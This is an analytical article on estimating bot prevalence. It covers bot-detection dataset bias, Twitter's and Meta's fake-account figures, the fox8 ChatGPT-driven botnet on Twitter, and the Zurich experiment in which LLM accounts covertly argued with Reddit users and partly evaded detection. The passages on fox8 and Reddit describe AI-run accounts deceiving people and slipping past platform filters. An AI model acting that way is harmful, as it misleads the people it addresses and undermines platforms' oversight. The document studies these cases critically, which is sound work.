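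Hays and colleagues accept these labels for their experiments, as other researchers do, but found no good evidence that people can tell bots from humans. Annotators often agree with one another, but this could just mean that they share an idea of what a bot looks like. Some datasets also leave out accounts that annotators disagreed on. *TwiBot-20* (2021), which introduced one of the most popular datasets, describes unusually careful labelling. Five annotators judged each account, and the team sent direct messages with questions to the unclear ones. *TwiBot-20* still calls the process prone to bias.

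Politics is one source of bias. In *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) asked 151 people to judge 24 Twitter accounts. The researchers expected participants to judge an ambiguous account to be a bot when they disagreed with its opinions, and found this in one subgroup of Twitter users. The University of Duisburg-Essen (2021) reported that supporters of the Democratic president tended to suspect Republican content and vice versa, and that participants mostly used detection software to confirm what they already believed. *Not our kind of crowd!*, a study of American voters, also found that partisanship distorts people's ability to spot bots. These studies tested ordinary users, not the people who labelled the benchmark datasets, so they don't show that any particular dataset is biased. But several of the datasets come from election debates, where the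 risk is presumably greatest.

The best evidence on how well people spot bots comes from experiments in which the researchers made the bots and so know which accounts they are. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a small social network for research. It had 80 bots and 225 recruited participants, of whom 86 took an active part and could report accounts they suspected. Of the 30 accounts that received a single report, 14 were bots, and 38 of the 80 bots received none. An annotator who studies one account at a time might do better than these participants, who were using the network normally.

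### One question was enough

Hays and colleagues trained decision trees that ask at most four yes/no questions in a row, few enough for a person to see why each account got its label. On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets, a tree with a single question classified 98% of the accounts correctly, compared with an essentially perfect score for a neural network that analysed tweets. On caverlee-2011, a tree with two questions classified 91% correctly, compared with 99% for the best published detector.

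In the cresci-2017 dataset, a simple rule could separate humans from bots by checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on using Twitter to follow natural disasters. When someone tweeted about an earthquake, an automated account replied to ask for details, and anyone who answered sensibly could count as human. The bots came from other sources and included spammers who promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome, a phone app and products on Amazon. The rule therefore detected which source an account came from, which has nothing to do with automation. On Twitter as a whole, where few people tweet about earthquakes, it would label nearly everyone a bot.

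Other datasets had similar giveaways. The spam accounts in caverlee-2011 were collected over about eight months from December 2009. Spam accounts tend not to last long, so very few of them had been opened more than a month before the project began, and an account's opening date was a strong clue to whether it was spam. In TwiBot-20, the best single clue was whether Twitter had verified the account. Using that alone gave 82% accuracy, compared with 87% for the best published detector. It probably worked so well because the team had started its search from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

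### Results on an unfamiliar dataset

If a detector has learned what bots are like, it should also work on accounts from a dataset it has never seen. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Questions in a row, at most | Shallow tree trained on this dataset | Forest trained on the other datasets |
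|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The forests did little better than chance on seven of the ten. Hays and colleagues attribute the three exceptions to accounts that appear in more than one dataset and to teams that collected and labelled accounts in similar ways. The forests used at most four numbers per account (followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists), so part of the gap between the last two columns comes from having less information. But with the same numbers, they scored between 0.71 and 0.83 on the datasets they were trained on.

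Detectors that score this low are nearly useless for counting bots. The correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At a balanced accuracy of 0.56, the divisor is 0.12, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of about eight points in the corrected share. The published scores for TwiBot-20 imply that the forest caught about a third of the bots and flagged nearly a quarter of the humans. It would flag roughly 23% of accounts on a platform where 2% are bots, and roughly 25% on one where 20% are.

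Shallow decision trees could even tell which dataset an account came from. For spam bots from seven datasets, they reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.14 for guessing. For example, pornographic spam accounts in one dataset had liked several tweets, while most spammers in the other datasets hadn't.

Detectors trained on different data should also disagree about the same accounts, and they do. *Bot, or not?* (2021), by Keller, Klinger and others, applied two detection tools, Botometer and Tweetbotornot, and a "heavy automation" criterion to 122,884 Twitter accounts in five political debates. The estimated share of bots depended strongly on the method. The comparison doesn't show which method was wrong, and some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of a bot.

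Detectors of AI-written text have the same weakness. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a detector on ten kinds of text that were not in its training data. At a usable threshold, the detector labelled most of the human-written text as machine-generated. It was extremely confident in 99.4% of cases, so users could not have spotted the errors from its scores.

### The reply from the makers of the datasets

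In March 2023, Cresci and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper as a reply to Hays and colleagues. Cresci had helped build four of the eleven datasets. In the reply, he and his colleagues accept that detectors trained on labelled accounts struggle with unfamiliar bots, and point out that several earlier papers had already found this. They dispute how Hays and colleagues reached the result and how much they concluded from it.

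Cresci and colleagues say that the "earthquake" tree relied on information leakage, which means letting a model use information that it wouldn't have when classifying unknown accounts. They say it exploited knowledge of the keyword used to collect the human accounts. But Hays and colleagues gave the tree every word in the tweets, and discovered where the accounts came from only after it had picked "earthquake". The leak is in the dataset, so any detector that reads tweets, including the neural network with the perfect score, had access to the same clue.

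Cresci and colleagues also call it unfair to compare trees tailored to single datasets with general detectors, which they think it safe to assume would do better elsewhere. They are right that the comparison leaves a gap, because it shows that a detector can score well on these datasets without recognising automation, but not that the published detectors did so. The tests on unfamiliar datasets don't settle this either, because Hays and colleagues used simple forests rather than the best detectors. But Cresci and colleagues offer no measurements to support their assumption, and it is up to a detector's developers to show that it works outside its test data.

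In their 2025 version, Cresci and colleagues argue that nobody is to blame for biased datasets. Bots come in botnets, groups that one operator creates for one purpose, so the bots in any collection will resemble one another. This explains the bias among the bots well, but not the bias among the human accounts. The earthquake tweets were in the human half of cresci-2017, and Hays and colleagues could often tell which of six datasets a human account came from. If Cresci and colleagues are right that nobody can assemble a representative sample of bots, then nobody can measure a detector's sensitivity, and the outlook for counting bots is worse than Hays and colleagues suggest.

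Their strongest point is about unsupervised detectors, which Hays and colleagues didn't test. These detectors look for unusual patterns without learning from labels, so they can't pick up a dataset's quirks in training. Many examine groups of accounts. One technique, which Cresci helped to develop, represents each account's actions as a DNA-like sequence and looks for groups with similar sequences. An account that seems ordinary on its own can stand out if hundreds of others retweet the same posts in the same order.

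Hays and colleagues' criticism of bot detectors in general therefore goes further than their experiments. But researchers still have to check unsupervised detectors against labels. In rtbust-2019, suspicious retweet timing helped identify the bots, and the best published detector for that dataset uses the same clue, so its high score is little evidence that it would detect other bots. Methods that look for coordinated groups can also miss an agent that acts alone and flag people who coordinate by choice, so the number of coordinated accounts could be higher or lower than the number of bots.

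### Newer datasets and newer tests

Cresci and colleagues also objected that the datasets were old, the newest being from 2020. A larger successor to TwiBot-20 came out in 2022, but most of its labels depend partly on earlier detectors. According to *TwiBot-22* (2022), experts labelled 1,000 accounts by hand. For the rest, the team combined eight hand-written rules with the predictions of seven bot detection models, and trained a classifier on the result to produce the final labels. A new detector's score on this dataset therefore partly measures its agreement with older detectors, and a mistake they all make counts as the right answer. *CSC* (2026), which presents a detector for the LLM era, still uses TwiBot-22 as its primary test and tests LLM-driven bots only in a small extra experiment with Reddit data.

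In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on unfamiliar data with stronger detectors. They trained on 13 older datasets and tested on TwiBot-20 and on fox8, a set that includes LLM-driven accounts. They report macro-F1, which averages the scores for finding bots and finding humans, each combining precision and recall. A random forest scored 60% on TwiBot-20 and 23% on fox8.

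Their own method scored 77% and 94%. It uses an LLM to turn each account's posts into a short summary in a fixed format. It also trains one network to guess which dataset an account came from and another to make those guesses fail. This training is meant to remove the clue that Hays and colleagues found.

This is the best evidence so far that detectors can work on new data, though the result for TwiBot-20 is less impressive than it looks. The method classified 80% of those accounts correctly. Checking only whether an account was verified had classified 82% correctly, although that rule was trained on TwiBot-20 itself. One of the method's 13 training datasets consists of verified celebrities, so it could have learned the same shortcut there if it had access to verification status, which Qiao and colleagues mention as a typical profile attribute.

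La Gatta and colleagues avoided doubtful labels by using the bots from the five-day experiment. The detector BotBuster had scored 97% on cresci-2017, but it classified only 52% of the experiment's accounts correctly in a test where about half were bots. It caught 43% of the bots and, judging by the published figures, flagged about 38% of the humans. When it was trained on TwiBot-20, its accuracy fell from 82% to 56%. The test was hard because the platform was unfamiliar and the bots had learned by trial and error to avoid a different detector, RFS.

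The detectors scored higher after training on some of the experiment's own accounts. BotBuster reached 61%, and RFS reached 72%, up from 47% when it was trained on TwiBot-20. That is close to the 75% RFS had scored on TwiBot-20 itself, although the whole experiment had only 305 accounts.

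## What platforms report about themselves: Twitter and Meta

Outside researchers mostly judge an account by its public profile and posts. The company that runs a platform also has private records on each account, can sample its users at random and can see accounts that never post, so its own estimate ought to be the best available. Twitter and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both published such estimates for years, and both companies' figures were usually around 5%. Twitter's figure became an issue in a lawsuit over the $44 billion purchase of the company, which made part of its method public.

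### How Twitter arrived at "fewer than 5%"

Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022. *How many bots are on Twitter?* (Nieman Lab, 2022) recounts that he repeatedly questioned the company's figure for fake and spam accounts, then put the deal on hold and demanded more proof. When he tried to withdraw in July, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and he countersued. *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) reproduces Twitter's reply to the countersuit, which sets out Musk's claims and answers them paragraph by paragraph.

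In its annual report for 2021, Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts averaged fewer than 5% of its monetizable daily active users (mDAU) in the fourth quarter. mDAU counts accounts that logged in on a given day through twitter.com, a Twitter app able to show ads, or a paid Twitter product, and it averaged 217 million that quarter. Twitter warned that its estimate of false or spam accounts involved "significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

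The estimate covered only accounts that had passed earlier checks. Twitter typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day during or shortly after sign-up, and each week it locked millions more that couldn't pass a test such as a CAPTCHA or phone verification. It then randomly sampled 100 mDAU accounts a day, about 9,000 a quarter. People reviewed each sampled account more than once, using both public and private data.

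The private data mattered because most mDAU accounts log in without tweeting or doing anything else that others can see. A reviewer with only public information would have had little evidence for judging those accounts.

### Why the sample was large enough

Musk complained that 100 accounts a day was less than 0.00005% of daily users. Twitter called this an elementary statistical error, and it was right. The precision of a random sample depends on how many accounts are in it and hardly at all on the size of the population. For a share of 5% and a sample of 9,000, the usual 95% margin of error is

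1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 9,000) = 0.0045

or about half a percentage point either way. One day's 100 accounts would have a margin of more than four points, but Twitter combined the days. If 10% of mDAU had been spam, a quarter's sample would have contained about 900 spam accounts, and the chance of drawing fewer than 450 is negligible.

That reasoning holds only if the sample is random. Musk alleged that Twitter's chief executive and chief financial officer couldn't explain how the company selected the accounts. Twitter answered that it selected them randomly, and no outsider has published a check of that claim.

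### What the reviewers could miss

A stronger objection concerns the reviewers' accuracy. The correction formula for classifiers applies to people as well. If reviewers label exactly 5% of the sample as false or spam, the true share depends on their error rates:

| Share of spam accounts that reviewers catch | True share if they flag no genuine accounts | True share if they flag 2% of genuine accounts |
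|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 25% | 20% | 13% |

These differences are much larger than a sampling error of half a percentage point. Repeated review reduces only some mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 20% of spam accounts through carelessness, a majority vote will miss about 10%. But if the 20% are accounts that look genuine to anybody, all three reviewers will miss the same ones, and the vote will still miss 20%.

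Musk also alleged that the reviewers applied "unidentified standards" and that Twitter wouldn't reveal how often it overruled them. Twitter replied that it had explained its criteria to him and shown him the reviewers' decisions. Its statement to investors didn't include the criteria, the decisions or an error rate. The statement also gave only an upper limit, so a rise from 1% to 4.9% would not have changed the wording.

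### One third of visible accounts

In his countersuit, Musk said a preliminary analysis by his experts showed that one third of "visible accounts" may have been false or spam in early July 2022. From this, he derived a "conservative floor" of 10% of mDAU, twice Twitter's figure.

The analysis ran Botometer on accounts from Twitter's Firehose, a live feed of activity on the platform. Twitter objected that many of these accounts weren't part of mDAU, and that most mDAU accounts weren't in the Firehose because they did nothing visible. A hypothetical platform shows how much this can matter. It has 1,000 daily users, of whom 300 post, including all 50 spam accounts. Another 75 spam accounts post through outside software and never open an app that shows ads, so they aren't counted in mDAU.

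| Population | Accounts | Spam | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users (mDAU) | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Daily users who post | 300 | 50 | 17% |
| All visible accounts | 375 | 125 | 33% |

In this example, Twitter's 5% and Musk's one third are both correct, but Musk's 10% would not be. Only 50 of the 125 visible spam accounts should be divided by the 1,000 daily users, which gives 5%. Dividing all 125 by 1,000 wrongly gives 12.5%.

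For people reading Twitter, the share of visible accounts that were spam was arguably the more relevant figure. A company can choose a denominator that suits ad sales and still mislead readers about what they encounter. But Musk's estimate was a poor measure of visible spam too. Kaicheng Yang, who helped build Botometer and maintained it, told the BBC that the 33% "doesn't mean anything" (*Doubts cast over Elon Musk's Twitter bot claims*, reposted by SLPI). Musk's team hadn't approached him before using Botometer.

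In interviews quoted in Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*, Yang also warned against arbitrary thresholds and noted that many automated accounts are not spam. Earlier in 2022, Botometer had rated Musk's account as highly likely to be a bot.

Two data firms hired by Musk's side produced lower estimates. At a court hearing in September 2022, a lawyer for Twitter said that Cyabra had put the share of fake accounts at 11% and CounterAction at 5.3%. The lawyer chose evidence to help Twitter, but the figures are still awkward for Musk because his own advisers produced them. One estimate is about twice the other, and neither firm had the private data that Twitter's reviewers used.

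### Who gained from which number

Musk argued that Twitter's executives had reason to want a high user count. In his account, the company had switched to mDAU after its previous measure, monthly active users, had declined for three quarters. In 2020, executives missed their financial targets, and Twitter funded only 32% of their bonus pool. It then added mDAU to the bonus criteria and funded the whole pool for 2021. Twitter denied the allegations and called them irrelevant to the merger agreement.

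The bonus figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Twitter's revenue also rose by about a third in 2021, which might have filled the bonus pool anyway. A bonus that depends on mDAU still creates an incentive not to classify doubtful accounts as spam, because doing so lowers mDAU.

Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, described a different incentive in a whistleblower complaint that became public in August 2022. He argued that executives had good reason to keep spam bots out of mDAU, because bots don't buy the advertised products and advertisers who saw poor results might advertise elsewhere. But he said executives had little reason to measure bots among the millions of active accounts outside mDAU, which users also encountered. On this view, the 5% figure could be roughly right and still be a poor measure of how many bots were on Twitter.

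Musk also had a reason to favor a high spam figure. He wanted to get out of buying Twitter at $54.20 a share after the stock market had fallen, and he cited spam as one of his grounds.

Musk completed the purchase on 27 October 2022, before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on the number of spam accounts. A judge could have decided the case without estimating that number. Twitter pointed out that the merger agreement contained no promise about spam accounts. The agreement promised only that the company's filings with the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), contained no materially false statements, and an error would have freed Musk only if it had a "material adverse effect" on the company.

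### What X has disclosed since

Musk took Twitter private and renamed it X. His AI company, xAI, acquired X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to define user figures again, this time for X and xAI's chatbot Grok together.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) uses the term "supported accounts" for any "human, bot or similar account" that logged in to X or Grok. The total may include fake, spam or bot accounts if they are active. "Daily posts" may likewise include AI-generated posts and posts from AI-managed accounts. Monthly active users are registered users who used X or Grok through a browser or mobile app in the past 30 days. This definition seems to exclude a program that posts only through X's programming interface, but not an AI agent that operates a browser.

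In its share prospectus, SpaceX reported more than 1.3 billion supported accounts over twelve months and about 550 million monthly users. The difference of 750 million includes anyone who tried Grok once in the autumn and never came back, as well as second accounts that people opened and abandoned, so it should not be read as a count of bots.

Techdirt's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was A Fantasy* takes the wording as an admission that much of X's activity is almost certainly bots and that the company apparently can't separate out the humans. That goes too far, because lawyers draft such definitions to protect a company from claims that it misled investors, and a definition that allows for bots is not evidence of how many there are. But the definition is less informative than the statement Musk attacked in 2022, which gave an upper limit on the share and specified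 the population it applied to.

X also sometimes announces removals. In July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the company had found and removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate their replies. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that in August X identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, of which 200 had posted against AI data centres. These counts include only the accounts X found, so the 42,000 could be nearly all the chatbot accounts on the platform or 1% of them.

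### What Meta counts as a fake account

Meta has published a more regular series. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* treats two kinds of account as fake: accounts created with malicious intent to violate Meta's policies, and personal profiles that represent a business, an organisation or a "non-human entity, such as a pet". Meta wants people to use Pages for the second kind instead.

Meta calls its main measure prevalence, the estimated share of active accounts that are fake. Like Twitter, Meta relies on human judgment. According to Opportimes' *Facebook*, a summary of Meta's disclosures to investors, reviewers look for names that seem fake and other behaviour that appears inauthentic to them. Meta warns in those disclosures that its estimates may change if it loses access to data signals or adopts new methods.

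Schultz (2019), in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, written when he was Meta's vice president of analytics, conceded that only the abusive accounts cause harm and that Meta directs its enforcement at them. Because Meta also counts pets' accounts as fake, the prevalence of fake accounts would not fall to zero even if Meta removed every scammer from Facebook. Schultz also expected some fake accounts always to remain because Meta waits to see how doubtful new accounts behave, since a sociable teenager who sends a lot of friend requests can look like a spammer.

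### Why removals don't measure what remains

Meta's other figure, the number of fake accounts it has acted against, attracts more attention. Segarra (2019), in *Facebook Removed 2.2 Billion Fake Accounts This Year*, reported one quarter's removals alongside Facebook's 2.38 billion active users, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that nearly half of Facebook's accounts were fake.

Schultz's description of the process shows why that is wrong. Meta blocks some attempts to create fake accounts, for instance by refusing all connections from certain internet addresses, and doesn't count them. It removes many other accounts within minutes of sign-up, and these count as removals but not towards prevalence, because they never become active. Only fake accounts that get past both stages and become active can affect prevalence. If a spammer creates a million accounts from one address and Meta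 deletes them at once, removals rise by a million but prevalence does not change.

The number of fake accounts that exist at a given moment depends on how long they last as well as how many are removed. Meta removed 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, about 12 million a day. If each had lasted ten minutes, about 83,000 would have existed at any one time. If just 1% had lasted thirty days, there would have been 3.6 million of those alone at any one time.

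The two measures moved quite differently during 2025:

| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts removed | Estimated share of active users |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 1 billion | 3% |
| Second | 687 million | 4% |
| Third | 692 million | 4% |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% |

The first-quarter removals were calculated by subtracting the other three quarters from the annual total of 3.5 billion in PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*. VAB is a trade group for television and video advertising, which competes with Facebook for advertisers' money. The shares for the first half of the year come from Social Media Today, and the figures for the second half come from Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under an EU code of conduct on disinformation. Someone who relied on removals would have thought the problem shrank by about a third in the spring, but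 the estimated share of fake accounts rose.

The rise from 3% to 5% is uncertain. If Meta rounds to the nearest whole number, the real increase could be anywhere from one to three percentage points. The denominator may also have changed. Social Media Today gave the third-quarter figure of 4% as a share of more than 3 billion monthly users, which would be at least 120 million accounts. In its report for the EU code, Meta gave the same 4% as a share of daily active people. These shares are not interchangeable, because a fake account that logs in once a month counts fully among monthly users but counts among daily users on only one day in thirty. Meta has also stopped publishing Facebook's monthly user numbers, so outsiders can no longer convert a monthly share into a number of accounts.

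Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that, of the fake accounts it acted on in late 2025, its systems had detected 99.9% before any user reported them. This figure can't be used as the method's sensitivity, because it covers only the accounts that Meta acted on. If a platform had a million fake accounts, and its software found 99,900 of them while users reported another 100, its rate would also be 99.9%, although nine in ten fake accounts had gone undetected.

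In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission accused Meta of failing to put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, often automatically. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it. It concerns accounts behind advertisements and doesn't estimate their number, so it can't show whether 5% is too low.

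### Changes to Meta's measurements

Meta still publishes the series, but now twice a year. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the first two quarters of the year. The new figures may be hard to compare with older ones, because Meta announced in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it would start using AI tools to help measure the prevalence of violating content. It didn't specify whether this included fake accounts.

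Even retraining human reviewers can change such a measure. In the same announcement, Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram had risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. It attributed this rise of roughly half to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples, and not to a real change on the platform. A similar change in how reviewers judge fake accounts could easily raise the estimate from 3% to 5%.

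Using AI for measurement could make larger samples affordable and apply the same criteria to every account. But Meta is also deploying more advanced AI to enforce its rules. If it used similar models for both, the measurement system would probably miss the same accounts that the enforcement system missed, and Meta would most undercount the kinds of accounts it was worst at catching. Human reviewers with access to private data are slow and make mistakes, but their mistakes are partly independent of the software's.

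### Where an account run by a language model would fall

None of these categories was designed to count AI agents. Consider someone who lets a language model write and publish everything on their own long-standing account, under their real name:

| Account | Twitter's "false or spam" | Meta's "fake" | SpaceX's "supported account" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model runs its real owner's account | Probably not, unless it spams | Probably not | Yes |
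| An agent has a personal profile and openly presents itself as an AI | Probably not, unless it spams | Yes, as a non-human entity | Yes |
| A person runs ten invented profiles by hand to sell fake tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for Twitter are guesses, because it never published its reviewers' full criteria. Those for Meta follow from its definition, under which an agent that is open about being an AI counts as fake, as does a dog with a profile. An agent that quietly takes over a person's profile doesn't count as fake, and Meta's reviewers would have little reason to suspect it, since the name is real and the account has years of ordinary history. If a tenth of Facebook's users handed their profiles to an agent, the estimate of 5% might not change.

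X has come closest to a rule about such accounts. Bier said the 42,000 accounts were removed because using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop" runs counter to X's mission. Read literally, that covers an LLM-driven account even if it has a real owner and sells nothing. But if the owner approves replies, that usually happens outside the platform, so even X's private data may show only that a reply came from a logged-in account, not whether anyone read it first.

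## Accounts run by language models: the fox8 network and the Reddit experiment

Researchers rarely know for certain that a language model runs an account. In 2023, the operator of a group of Twitter accounts let a chatbot's refusal messages slip into their posts. Two years later, a team at the University of Zurich admitted that it had run AI accounts on Reddit for months. The Twitter case proves that somebody was using a chatbot to run accounts in bulk, but not how many such accounts went unnoticed. The Reddit operators knew every account they had created, so researchers can work out how many the platform caught.

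### A search for refusal messages

ChatGPT refuses some requests, and in early 2023 its refusals often included the words "as an AI language model". A program that posts the chatbot's output to Twitter without checking it will post the refusals too. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to late April 2023 and found it in 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

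Most of these accounts were probably human. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of them by hand and judged that 76 belonged to people who had posted or retweeted something ChatGPT wrote. The other 24 looked like bots that used an LLM, though the researchers warn that it was hard to be sure. Some of the suspected bots kept linking to the same three websites, which were presented as news outlets and had been registered within two days of each other that February. Yang and Menczer collected the 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to any of the three sites and named the group fox8 after one of them.

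The accounts' behaviour supports the idea that one operator ran them. Each followed about 13 others in the group, with little variation, and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two of the other accounts in the search results. They mostly promoted cryptocurrency and posted selfies copied from elsewhere on the internet. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old.

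Yang and Menczer found 1,205 tweets that revealed the accounts' use of an LLM. About 81% were refusals to write something harmful, and another 12% were replies to instructions that ChatGPT couldn't carry out, such as reading a particular tweet. Harmless instructions seldom trigger a refusal, so the search overrepresented harmful ones, and the 81% figure doesn't show that the network mostly produced abuse.

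### Why the count is only a floor

The search could find an account only if its model refused a request and its operator let the refusal be posted, which is why Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg". Their count of 1,140 accounts is therefore a minimum, though a slightly uncertain one, because they can't guarantee that ChatGPT wrote everything the accounts posted. Dividing it by the 217 million daily users that Twitter reported for the end of 2021 gives a share of 0.0005%, but this isn't a useful estimate, because the true share could be hundreds of times higher without contradicting anything in the paper.

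Their figures suggest that the lower bound could be higher. If 24 of the 100 accounts checked by hand were bots, the full search results contained about 2,200 bots, or between 1,500 and 3,000 allowing for the small sample. The results therefore probably included hundreds of LLM-driven accounts unrelated to fox8.

The fox8 network may also have been much larger than 1,140 accounts, because Yang and Menczer counted only members that had posted the phrase. The number of repeat slips gives a rough idea of how many members had not. Suppose slips happen at random, at an average of λ per account. Among accounts with at least one slip, the average number is then

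λ / (1 − e^(−λ))

The 1,140 accounts had 1,205 slips, an average of 1.06, which gives a λ of about 0.11. At that rate only one account in ten would ever have slipped, so the whole network would have had nearly 11,000 accounts. This estimate is fragile. An average of 1.2 would have given about 3,600 accounts, and a fault that made many accounts slip at once would break the assumption behind the calculation. The estimate does fit the follower counts, though. The known accounts had 74 followers on average, of whom only about 14 were known members of fox8. The other 60 could have been real people, unrelated bots or undiscovered members of the network.

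### How existing detectors scored fox8

Botometer, which then scored accounts from 0 to 5, caught almost none of the fox8 accounts at a threshold of 2.5. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT came out, and a fox8 account examined on its own looked much like a person's.

Yang and Menczer also tried two detectors of AI-written text. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the refusal messages. OpenAI's classifier gave the refusals high scores, but its scores for the accounts' other tweets were spread over the entire range. They averaged this classifier's scores for each account and chose the threshold that best separated the fox8 accounts from 1,140 human accounts. This method had an F1 score of 0.84, a measure that combines precision and recall.

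Yang and Menczer then ran the classifier on accounts drawn from a random sample of tweets from May 2023. Of the 1,986 accounts with at least one usable tweet in English, it flagged 815, or 41%. They examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60, well over the threshold of 52.7. Among accounts with at least four usable tweets, the average score did not differ significantly from that of the known humans.

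### Thirty-four accounts on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The Zurich team wanted to know whether an LLM could earn deltas from people who didn't know they were talking to one.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft paper, describes how the accounts worked between November 2024 and March 2025. A program selected new posts, and LLMs wrote 16 candidate replies to each. Another model chose the best reply in a knockout tournament, and one of the team's accounts posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. For some posts, an LLM also read the author's recent history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics so that the reply could appeal to them. The models wrote every comment, but a researcher reviewed each one for harmful content,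 so the results may not apply to unsupervised agents.

After the experiment became public, the researchers answered questions on the forum, and *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reported their answers. The researchers said they had tried to launch 34 accounts, but within two weeks 21 were under a shadow ban, which hides an account's posts from everyone else. The remaining 13 together made 10 to 15 posts a day, roughly 0.2% of the forum's daily total of about 7,000.

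Reddit has confirmed this only in general terms. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, as writing that the company was "able to detect many of these fake accounts". It also describes some confusion over the order of events and asks why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain before it banned the accounts. According to the researchers, the 21 bans came at the start, months before anyone complained. This is compatible with Lee's statement that Reddit didn't know about the experiment, since a platform can hide an account without knowing who is behind it.

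The number of comments is less certain. The draft counts the posts that the accounts had commented on (1,061) rather than the comments themselves. The forum's moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. With Reddit's permission, the moderators later released an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, counted 1,532 comments in it, made by 33 accounts across five Reddit forums. Deleted comments may explain some of the gap, but no published source reconciles the totals.

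### An accidental test of sensitivity

If Reddit's systems caught 21 of 34 accounts, their sensitivity was 62%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is wide, from 45% to 76%. If a platform with sensitivity in that range caught 1,000 LLM-driven accounts with no false alarms, it would have had about 1,300 to 2,200 such accounts in total.

This is one of very few sensitivity figures for LLM-driven accounts on a live platform, and it has a complete denominator, which fox8 lacks. But it can't safely be applied to other accounts, because the interval treats the 34 accounts as separate tests, although one team ran them all with the same software. If Reddit's systems detected something the accounts had in common, such as how the team had set them up, they could easily have caught all of another operator's accounts, or none.

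It's also doubtful that Reddit detected the use of AI. Spam filters catch new accounts for many other reasons, and the timing suggests that this is what happened. Reddit caught 21 accounts in the first two weeks and apparently none of the other 13 in the following months, even though it had seen far more of their writing by then. With only 13 accounts left, the true catch rate after the first two weeks could still have been as high as about a quarter. The share of comments that Reddit hid was probably much lower than the 62% of accounts it caught, since the remaining accounts had several more months to post.

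Reddit also hasn't disclosed how many new human accounts it shadow-banned in the same period, so nobody can calculate the specificity, and the correction formula needs both sensitivity and specificity. The experiment doesn't help estimate how many other accounts on r/changemyview were LLM-driven either. Alpert and Adams point out that some of the users who awarded deltas may have been bots themselves.

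### Whether people notice

The Zurich researchers, who ran the accounts themselves, wrote in their draft that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". But they could observe only what users wrote in public. Someone who suspected a comment might have ignored it or reported it privately to the moderators. Still, the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, so many readers evidently took the comments at face value.

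Controlled tests also suggest that people are poor at recognising AI writing, although most of these tests ask about single posts rather than accounts. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 43% of the model-altered posts. They correctly identified 67% of the human posts and mistook about 22% for AI. (The rest of the answers were "don't know".) Correcting a count of AI posts for these error rates would magnify any error in the flagged share nearly fivefold. Asking the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to recognise.

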